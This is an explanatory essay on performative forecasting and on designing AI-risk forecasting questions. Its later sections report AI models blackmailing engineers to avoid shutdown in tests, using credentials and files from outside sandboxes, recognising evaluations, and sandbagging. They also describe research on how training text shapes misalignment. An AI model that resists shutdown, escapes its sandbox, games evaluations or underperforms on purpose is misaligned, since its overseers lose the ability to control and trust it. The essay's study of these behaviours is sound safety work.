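In the 1920s the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy in public, because people would react to the forecast and make it wrong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private forecast, which cannot affect the event, from a public one, which can.

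Suppose a laboratory has a 40% chance of a serious incident this year if nobody publishes a forecast. The higher the published probability *p*, the more precautions it takes, so the chance falls to 0.4 − 0.3*p*. A correct public forecast has to equal the chance that it produces:

*p* = 0.4 − 0.3*p*, so *p* = 0.4/1.3 ≈ 31%.

If the forecaster publishes her private figure of 40%, the laboratory takes more care and the chance falls to 28%. If she then revises her forecast to 28%, the laboratory relaxes a little and the chance rises to 31.6%. If she publishes 31.6%, the chance falls to 30.5%, and further revisions settle at about 31%.

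A correct forecast exists whenever the event's chance responds continuously to the published forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain why with a drawing in *Performative Prediction*. The drawing is a square with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A continuous response is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

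To find the right number, the forecaster still has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe her, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the laboratory takes the forecast only half as seriously, so that the chance falls to 0.4 − 0.15*p*, the correct forecast is 35% instead of 31%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that when the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

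The laboratory's reaction to a forecast may also be abrupt. Suppose it does nothing until the published probability reaches 25%, then adopts precautions that cut the chance of the event from 40% to 10%. No public forecast can then be correct, because the chance stays at 40% if the forecast is below 25% and falls to 10% otherwise. A forecaster who kept revising her forecast to match the latest chance would alternate between 40% and 10% forever.

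Randomising the forecast helps only in a limited sense. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who picks her number partly by chance can match the outcomes on average, even when the reaction jumps. Here she could toss a coin to choose between publishing 24.9% and 25%. Incidents would then happen 25% of the time, halfway between 40% and 10%, so her forecasts would look accurate over many such cases. But they would be almost useless to a reader, because the true chance in each case would be either 40% or 10%. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass such tests of accuracy while explaining none of the variation in what happens.

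In practice, the forecaster probably doesn't know the laboratory's exact threshold. If she thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 15% and 35%, her estimate of the chance of an incident falls gradually as her forecast rises through that range, instead of dropping suddenly at one value. A forecast of 25% has a 50% chance of triggering the precautions. She therefore estimates the chance of an incident at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%, so her forecast is correct given what she knows.

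Reactions to a published forecast can also make more than one forecast correct. Take the question whether a leading developer will skip its usual safety tests this year to release a model sooner. If the published probability is below 30%, the developers trust each other to keep testing, and the chance is 10%. If it is 30% or more, each fears that a rival will get ahead, and the chance rises to 50%. Forecasts of 10% and 50% would both be correct, so a reader could not tell from the forecaster's accuracy that she had helped to cause the outcome.

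### Why scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. A model that recommends videos, for example, can become more accurate by learning what people like or by changing what they watch until they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Perdomo and colleagues distinguished a *stable* model, which fits the data its own use produces, from an *optimal* one, which has the smallest error after people have reacted to it. The two can differ because another model might produce data that are easier to predict.

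Someone forecasting AI incidents for a Brier score has the same two routes. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that the mathematician John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. At a correct forecast *p*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. That is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%, so in the example of the skipped safety tests, the forecaster would rather publish 10%, which is also better for safety. If the two correct forecasts had been 50% and 95%, she would have preferred 95%, with an expected score of 0.0475, even though publishing it would make the bad outcome almost certain.

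*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. A Brier score would make the AI indifferent between 10% and 90%, because either outcome is easy to predict.

The paper also proves that the best-scoring forecast is usually not a correct one. For the laboratory that reacts gradually, the expected Brier score is 0.4 − 1.1*p* + 1.6*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 34%. Publishing 34% reduces the actual chance to just under 30%, so the forecaster exaggerates the danger by more than four percentage points. This improves her expected score only from 0.213 to 0.211. Her incentive is much stronger when the laboratory's reaction jumps.

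| How the subject reacts | Correct public forecasts | Forecast with the best expected Brier score | Actual chance after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory takes gradually more care | 31% | 34% | 30% |
| Laboratory acts once the forecast reaches 25% | None | 25% | 10% |
| Developers skip tests if they expect rivals to | 10% and 50% | 10% | 10% |

Changing the scoring rule offers limited help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, an organiser who knows the most a forecast could influence the outcome can design a rule that makes the error as small as she likes. But she might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error as small as she likes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that discourages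 manipulation in a model where the user can also carry out audits.

Spreading the influence over many people is more practical. Oesterheld and colleagues find that when each trader in a prediction market has little weight, the price ends up close to a correct forecast, because nobody gains much by steering the outcome. One forecaster among 500 on Metaculus should also have little to gain, but a single famous forecaster, or one AI system whose probabilities every newspaper quotes, would have more.

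### Forecasts that AI models read

The clearest example of an AI company reacting to a published warning is Anthropic's response to its own tests. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later looked for the causes and changed its training. It would be much harder to show that a probability on a forecasting site had prompted such a change, because the test results that raise a forecast also reach the company directly.

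What people write about AI models can affect how the models behave, because developers train them on text from the web. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic said it believed the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If so, forecasts that AI will deceive people might contribute to such deception. But this is the researchers' preferred hypothesis, not an established cause, and Silicon Canals corrected its coverage on this point in October 2026.

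In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. Each model then answered 4,174 questions with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. About two-thirds of the questions involved situations like those in the invented documents.

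| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with related documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices by six points on related questions and had no effect on the others. But after all four models were trained further to be helpful and safe, the model trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the documents only near the end of the initial training, the harmful effect persisted. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger and more durable effect. When the researchers told the fully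 trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying out a deception. The link to forecasting is indirect too. Tice and colleagues used *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, to write some of the test questions, including one on whether an AI would secretly make its successor loyal to itself, but the added documents described AI systems making particular choices and didn't give probabilities. Those documents made up 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) in the main stage of training, equivalent to some 7 million pages of forecasting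 questions at about 700 tokens per page, so one more question about AI deception is very unlikely to make a measurable difference.

Other experiments have had mixed results on how far text can change a model's behaviour. They concern *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also begins to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated this effect in 2025 with documents that separated cheating from being bad. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), similar documents persuaded a model that cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief even in debates, but learning to cheat still made it misbehave in other ways. Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour didn't prevent emergent misalignment either. A model can evidently repeat what it has read about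 AI without acting on it, so there is little reason yet to stop publishing forecasts of misaligned AI.

A question that quotes an alignment test in full could spoil the measurement it relies on, particularly with models that recognise tests. Silicon Canals notes that Anthropic's later models, which scored zero on the blackmail test, may have been trained on descriptions of it.

### Sealing the forecast

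An organiser can keep a forecast secret until the event is over. The forecaster saves her probability in a file and publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if she altered the file. After the deadline she reveals the file, and anyone can check it against the code. The subject can't react to a forecast it can't see, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty again.

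Sealing a forecast gives a cleaner test of the forecasters, but it also prevents the laboratory from acting on the warning. With the laboratory that reacts gradually, the chance of an incident stays at the sealed forecast of 40%, whereas a correct public forecast would have lowered it to 31%. Across a hundred such laboratories, sealing would lead to about nine more incidents. Delaying publication until the laboratory has fixed its plans has the same drawback, because the warning comes too late to use. If the question itself is public, the laboratory may still become more careful just because it knows that experts are discussing it. Shah told his forecasters to ignore this kind of effect.

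A lottery can preserve most of the benefit of publishing. The organiser collects all the forecasts, seals one in ten at random, publishes the rest, and scores only the sealed ones. Forecasters don't know which forecasts will be scored, so they do best by always giving the probability that would apply if nobody saw the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a similar proposal for AI forecasters, which would predict only what happens in a world their forecast cannot influence. Readers would have to understand that a published 40% means "40% if nobody reacts", and that the true probability should be lower once the laboratory reacts.

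### Asking about the response

A question writer can also make the reaction a condition of the question. For the laboratory with the 25% threshold, she could ask for the chance of an incident if it adopts the precautions by 1 March and the chance if it doesn't. The correct answers are 10% and 40%, whatever forecast the laboratory reads. The laboratory also needs these figures to decide whether the precautions are worth taking. As in Metaculus's conditional pairs, the forecast whose condition turns out to be false is not scored.

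Readers can easily misinterpret such a pair. Suppose the laboratory takes precautions only with its most worrying models, which lowers their chance of an incident from 70% to 20%. Its other models have a 10% chance without precautions. The correct conditional forecasts are then 20% with precautions and 10% without, so the precautions appear to double the risk. The question should therefore describe the model as well as the response, so that both forecasts are about the same model.

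Leaving one forecast unscored also lets a forecaster manipulate the decision. She would rather be scored on the case with precautions, where the chance is 10%, than on the case without them, where it is 40%, because her expected Brier score is better (0.09 instead of 0.24). She could therefore announce that the chance without precautions is 90%. If this frightens the laboratory into acting, the false forecast is never scored. One known remedy is for the decision-maker to choose at random some of the time, so that every forecast has some chance of being scored. A laboratory shouldn't decide at random whether to take a precaution it believes essential, but it could randomise which of several similar projects receives a new safeguard first.

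Question writers can also forecast steps that the subject doesn't control. Whether any AI system will pass a fixed, independently run test of hacking skill by 2028 depends on the whole industry, and one cautious laboratory can hardly change the answer. The writer can then add a conditional question about the laboratory. If the chance that such a system exists is 50%, and the chance of an incident given that it exists and the laboratory adds no safeguards is 20%, the chance that both happen without new safeguards is 10%. The laboratory decides whether to add safeguards, but it has little control over the 50%. A widely believed forecast of rapid progress could still raise that figure by attracting investment that speeds progress up.

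### Scoring a warning that worked

Doctors forecast illness partly in order to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that acting on such forecasts can make the model behind them look less accurate. The same can happen to someone who warns about AI. Suppose she correctly gives each of 100 laboratories a 40% chance of an incident if it does nothing. They all take precautions, and 10 incidents happen instead of 40. If the organiser scores her on the raw outcomes, her average Brier score is

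0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.18.

A complacent colleague who said 10% for every laboratory scores 0.09, half as much, even though he was wrong about what would happen without precautions. If the laboratories had believed him and done nothing, there would have been about 40 incidents, and he would have scored 0.33. Ranking forecasters by their raw scores would encourage everyone to listen to him next time.

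Conditional questions avoid this unfairness. Her 40% forecast goes unscored because the laboratories acted, and if she also forecast 10% for the case in which they did, she gets the same score as her colleague, 0.09. Neither gets credit for the 30 incidents that didn't happen, because nobody observed what the laboratories would have done without the warning.

The exemption needs limits, or a forecaster could claim that any false alarm was a warning that worked. The question should state in advance which precautions count, by what date the laboratory must adopt them, and who will check. If the laboratory only issues a reassuring statement and no incident follows, the forecast of 40% should count against her.

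## Two questions drafted in full: alignment progress and expert stance

A question can resolve cleanly and resist manipulation but still be uninformative, so before writing criteria, an author should check whether the answer would change what people believe about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to measure this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023.

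### Whether the answer would change anyone's mind

The study brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

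Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would change their beliefs the most. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a certain question has a 20% chance of resolving yes, which would raise her belief to 26%, and an 80% chance of resolving no, which would lower it to 6%. Her figures are consistent, because

0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%.

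People easily forget the reassuring outcome in this calculation. If she said a no would leave her at 10%, the average would be 13.2%, so her current estimate should already be above 10%.

The Brier score gives one measure of the answer's value to her. With a forecast of 10%, her expected score on the catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Learning the answer to the question improves this to 0.0836 on average. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would improve it to zero, so the question is worth 0.0064/0.09, or about 7%, as much as the oracle. Using its own measures, the institute found that at least half of the participants in each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much as an oracle.

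Unclear criteria destroy much of this value. Suppose the resolver says yes in only 75% of cases where the event happened, and in 10% of cases where it didn't. A yes would raise her belief to 19% instead of 26%, and a no would lower it to 7.3% instead of 6%. The expected improvement falls from 0.0064 to 0.0024, so the question loses more than 60% of its value.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but a real demonstration would move them. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Resolving one of the top cruxes would still close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants. An answer can also inform both sides without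 bringing them together. If a finding raised one forecaster's estimate from 20% to 24% and another's from 0.1% to 3%, the gap would widen by about a point.

The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, a popular subject for forecasts, did not seem to be a strong crux for either group. Both groups would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, so it makes sense to ask about expert opinion as well as test results. Such questions call for caution, though, because experts who are all watching each other could change their minds together on little evidence.

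These results come from 22 people's guesses about how they would react to future news. Nobody yet knows whether they will react that way.

### A first draft on alignment

A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment where a model can work without access to anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted how often its models used files or passwords and other credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

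A careless author might turn this into "Will Anthropic's models stop breaking out of sandboxes?" This draft has two of the faults that FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* describes, an ambiguous trigger and a missing deadline. A better draft would be "Will Anthropic report a rate below 3% in its sandbox test before 1 January 2029?" This has a trigger and a deadline but still has at least five problems.

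The 3% threshold is too close to the latest result. If the test had 1,000 scenarios, a measured rate of 3.1% would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so a model that behaved no better than Mythos 5.2 could easily score below 3% by chance. A threshold of 1% would require a real improvement, and the fall from 39% to 3.3% suggests one is possible. Fixing the number in advance also helps. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects data about risks and then decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, without making clear what biology result would have been high enough.

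The draft also doesn't specify the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. According to Pogorelec, when those safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A sandbox test of Fable could therefore measure Opus 4.8's behaviour.

The third problem is that Anthropic runs the test, as OpenAI did with its own risk ratings. Asking for an "independent" evaluation would not be enough, because the word covers many arrangements. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses this, but a question writer may want an assessor who can publish the figures without the company's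 approval.

An outside assessor may also be unavailable. The British government's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents took action against real people during one of them. It could resume most of its testing only around the start of October 2026, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The question needs a second assessor and a date on which that assessor takes over.

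Finally, the draft doesn't specify which version of the test to use. Anthropic can train its models on the scenarios if they stay the same, but the results may not be comparable if they change.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a good test may measure only how a model behaves when it thinks somebody is testing it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

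A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting any differently. Anthropic has a narrower measure, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores how strongly the evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or even in which direction.

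The missing estimate could matter a great deal. A model that suspected a test in 96% of scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them would still have an overall rate of 3.1% if it used outside credentials or files in 78% of the remaining scenarios (0.031/0.04). An overall rate cannot rule out this pattern, though nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 fits it, and the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests.

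An author could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. If it showed suspicion in 96% of runs, 2,500 runs would leave 100 to count. A model with a true rate of 2% would have a 40% chance of scoring 1% or less. With 1,000 counted runs, that chance would fall to about 1%, while a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass 99% of the time. Collecting 1,000 would take about 25,000 runs, or fewer if the assessor can make the scenarios more realistic.

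The assessor should rerun Mythos 5.2 on the new scenarios and publish its rate for comparison, but should not try to keep the difficulty constant by rejecting scenarios unless the model again scores about 3%. If the new scenarios are more realistic, the model may be less likely to recognize that it is being tested, and its rate may rise. Rejecting the scenarios for that reason would discard the tests that the question needs.

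### The alignment question in full

The final version has three possible answers. If it had only two, a forecaster who expected no valid test would have to lower her probability of a good result, as traders did when they expected OpenAI to close its Superalignment team.

*In the first valid outside test completed before 1 January 2029 (UTC), how often will Anthropic's leading model use credentials or files from outside its sandbox: in at most 1% of counted runs, in more than 1%, or will there be no valid test?*

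- *Purpose*: The question is meant to track whether the model respects its limits when it doesn't suspect a test. The resolvers may use this purpose to settle unclear cases, but not to override a clear rule.
- *Model*: On 15 January 2028 the resolvers name the most capable model that Anthropic sells, including any that customers must apply to use. The assessor tests that version without filters that block requests or send them to another model.
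- *Test version*: The test follows the description of sandbox escapes in section 6.5.1 of the Mythos 5.2 system card, and the platform keeps a copy. The assessor writes new scenarios, which Anthropic does not see before the test.
- *Who runs it*: The AI Security Institute has until 30 June 2028 to complete the test. After that, METR may run it instead. Either must be free to publish the counts without Anthropic's consent.
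- *What counts*: Any use that the instructions did not permit counts, even if the model reports it afterwards. So does an attempt that the sandbox blocks.
- *Test recognition*: The assessor counts a run only if neither the model's written reasoning nor its internal activity shows it considering that it might be in a test. A valid test has at least 1,000 counted runs, and the assessor fixes the total number of runs in advance.
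- *Fallback rule*: If no assessor publishes a valid result before 1 April 2029, the question resolves as "no valid test", whatever Anthropic's own tests find.
- *Resolvers*: Three named people decide by majority and publish their reasons by 1 May 2029. The question also names two substitutes. None of the five may work for Anthropic, own a stake in it or bet on the question.

The author would have to ask both assessors before publishing the question. She could also give the draft to several AI forecasters and read their reasoning. FutureSearch recommends this as a cheap check, because if the forecasters argue about what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria are too loose.

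These rules leave Anthropic a good deal of influence, because it can cause "no valid test" by refusing access to the model's internal activity. Suppose the forecast is 20% for a rate of at most 1%, 30% for a higher rate and 50% for no valid test. A valid test then has a 20/50 = 40% chance of a good result. But if Anthropic allows testing only when it expects to do well, the chance that an untested model would get a good result is lower than 40%.

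A model might also suspect a test without leaving any sign the assessor can find. The runs that don't make the model suspicious may be unusually easy. And Anthropic could train its models specifically to respect sandboxes, in which case a good result would be genuine but provide little evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

The question's narrow subject limits how informative the answer can be. With the same forecast, a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might move to 7% after a good result, 13% after a bad one and 9.4% if there was no valid test. By the Brier measure, the question would be about 0.5% as informative as an oracle, compared with 7% in the earlier example. Similar questions about other kinds of misbehaviour would add information, though probably less than proportionally, because a model that does badly on one is likely to do badly on others.

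### A real question about hidden ability

*Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging* deals with a related behaviour. *Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to appear too weak to be dangerous. The question resolves yes if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or one of four named auditors confirms a case between 13 February 2026 and 31 December 2027.

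Its best feature is that it excludes cases where the testers told the model to underperform, or asked it to simulate a situation in which doing well would have bad consequences. Researchers have already shown that models can sandbag when prompted or trained to, so without this rule a staged demonstration could have resolved the question incorrectly.

Other parts are weaker. The title refers to confirmation by a lab "by 2027", but the criteria also accept confirmation by auditors and run to the end of that year. They allow the question to resolve yes on private confirmation, which forecasters could not check and an insider could trade on. One of the four auditors is the US AI Safety Institute, which the American government had renamed in June 2025, and the criteria don't mention a successor. The confirming source also has to judge that the model underperformed intentionally, in pursuit of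 a hidden goal. The sandbox question doesn't require a judgement about motive because it counts actions, although its assessor still has to decide whether the model suspected it was being tested.

The larger difference is in what a no would mean. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found no unprompted sandbagging in more than 2,700 transcripts, but it had also found no fully reliable way to detect it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model sandbags during the period, and a 25% chance that somebody detects and confirms it if so. After a no, the probability that a model sandbagged falls only to

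(0.3 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.25) = 24%.

A yes would be strong evidence, but it has only a 7.5% chance. The sandbagging question is in one respect harder for a company to influence than the sandbox question. It covers five developers, so a developer that keeps quiet or refuses access cannot prevent a yes about another developer.

### A first draft on expert opinion

The question "Will most AI experts want to stop building superintelligence by 2029?" is ambiguous. "By 2029" could be the date by which experts hold this view or the date by which they want the building to stop. "Experts" could mean alignment researchers, company executives or anyone who has published a paper about AI.

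*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes a more precise question: what percentage of machine-learning researchers with more than seven years' research experience would say that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first? The survey question is clear, but nobody is obliged to conduct the survey, and there is no list of the researchers. The document suggests a resolution council for questions without a source, but a council is a poor way to find out what thousands of researchers think when somebody could ask them.

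A survey needs a *sampling frame*, the list from which the organiser chooses people. One workable frame is everyone who published a main-conference paper in 2027 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. The organiser could choose 2,000 of them at random and spend more on each to avoid a response rate as low as AI Impacts had. If 40% reply, the organiser has 800 answers and a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Paying each respondent $100 would cost $80,000.

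A minimum response rate gives only limited protection. If 40% of the sample replies and 60% of those respondents agree with a statement, the share of the whole sample that agrees could be anywhere from 24% (0.4 × 0.6) to 84%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. A much higher minimum would narrow this range, but the survey would probably fail to reach it. The organiser can learn more by offering a larger payment to 100 of the people who didn't reply and publishing their answers separately.

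The funder of a survey that claims to represent a profession should have no part in choosing respondents. In the adversarial collaboration, the funder's staff recommended some of the concerned participants, which was reasonable for a study of people who disagree. The survey's funder should also pay in advance, so that it can't withdraw the money if opinion moves in a direction it dislikes.

### The expert stance question in full

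*What percentage of respondents will choose "agree" in the survey described below? A forecast of 40% means that you expect 40% of respondents to agree. It does not mean a 40% chance that most of them will.*

- *Sampling frame*: The organiser lists every author of a main-conference paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2027, includes each person once, and draws 2,000 at random. If one of the conferences did not take place, the other two are enough.
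- *Survey wording*: The first item reads, "Nobody should build AI systems that outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work until there is strong evidence that people can keep control of them." The choices are "agree", "disagree" and "don't know", and all three count towards the total.
- *Response-rate floor*: At least 800 of the 2,000 must answer this item. People whose email address no longer works count as not having answered.
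- *Dates*: The survey runs from 1 March to 31 May 2028, and the organiser publishes the result before 1 October 2028.
- *Organiser and funder*: A named university survey centre runs the survey. A named foundation that owns no shares in AI companies and doesn't campaign on AI policy deposits the full cost before the question opens. It has no say in the sample or the wording, and sees the result when the public does.
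- *If the survey is not run*: If the first centre hasn't published a valid result by 1 October 2028, a second named centre draws a new sample and repeats the survey by 31 January 2029. If it also misses the floor or hasn't published by 1 April 2029, the platform annuls the question. No other survey can take its place.
- *Resolver*: The platform's staff copy the percentage from the centre's report, to the nearest whole number.

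The centre should also run the survey once in 2027, with a different sample, so that forecasters have a reliable starting figure. Excluding other surveys makes annulment more likely, but small changes in wording affect researchers' answers so much that a substitute could measure something else.

The floor gives large employers a way to cancel the question. Suppose 44% of the sample would normally reply, and a quarter of those respondents work for a few AI companies. If the companies told their staff not to take part, the response rate would fall to 33%, below the floor for both surveys. Without a floor, the companies' absence would distort the result. If 20% of their staff and 60% of everyone else agreed with the statement, losing the staff's responses would raise measured agreement from 50% to 60%.

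The sampling frame leaves out company researchers who never publish at conferences, and they may know the most about the newest systems. Some respondents might let an AI assistant fill in the form. Random sampling makes it hard for campaigners to find the respondents, but campaigners can still try to persuade the whole profession before March 2028, and a widely reported forecast might help them.

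The statement also doesn't measure what respondents know, so it can't replace Shah's second test. The organiser could add a short knowledge test after the first item, but a longer survey would make it harder to get 800 replies.
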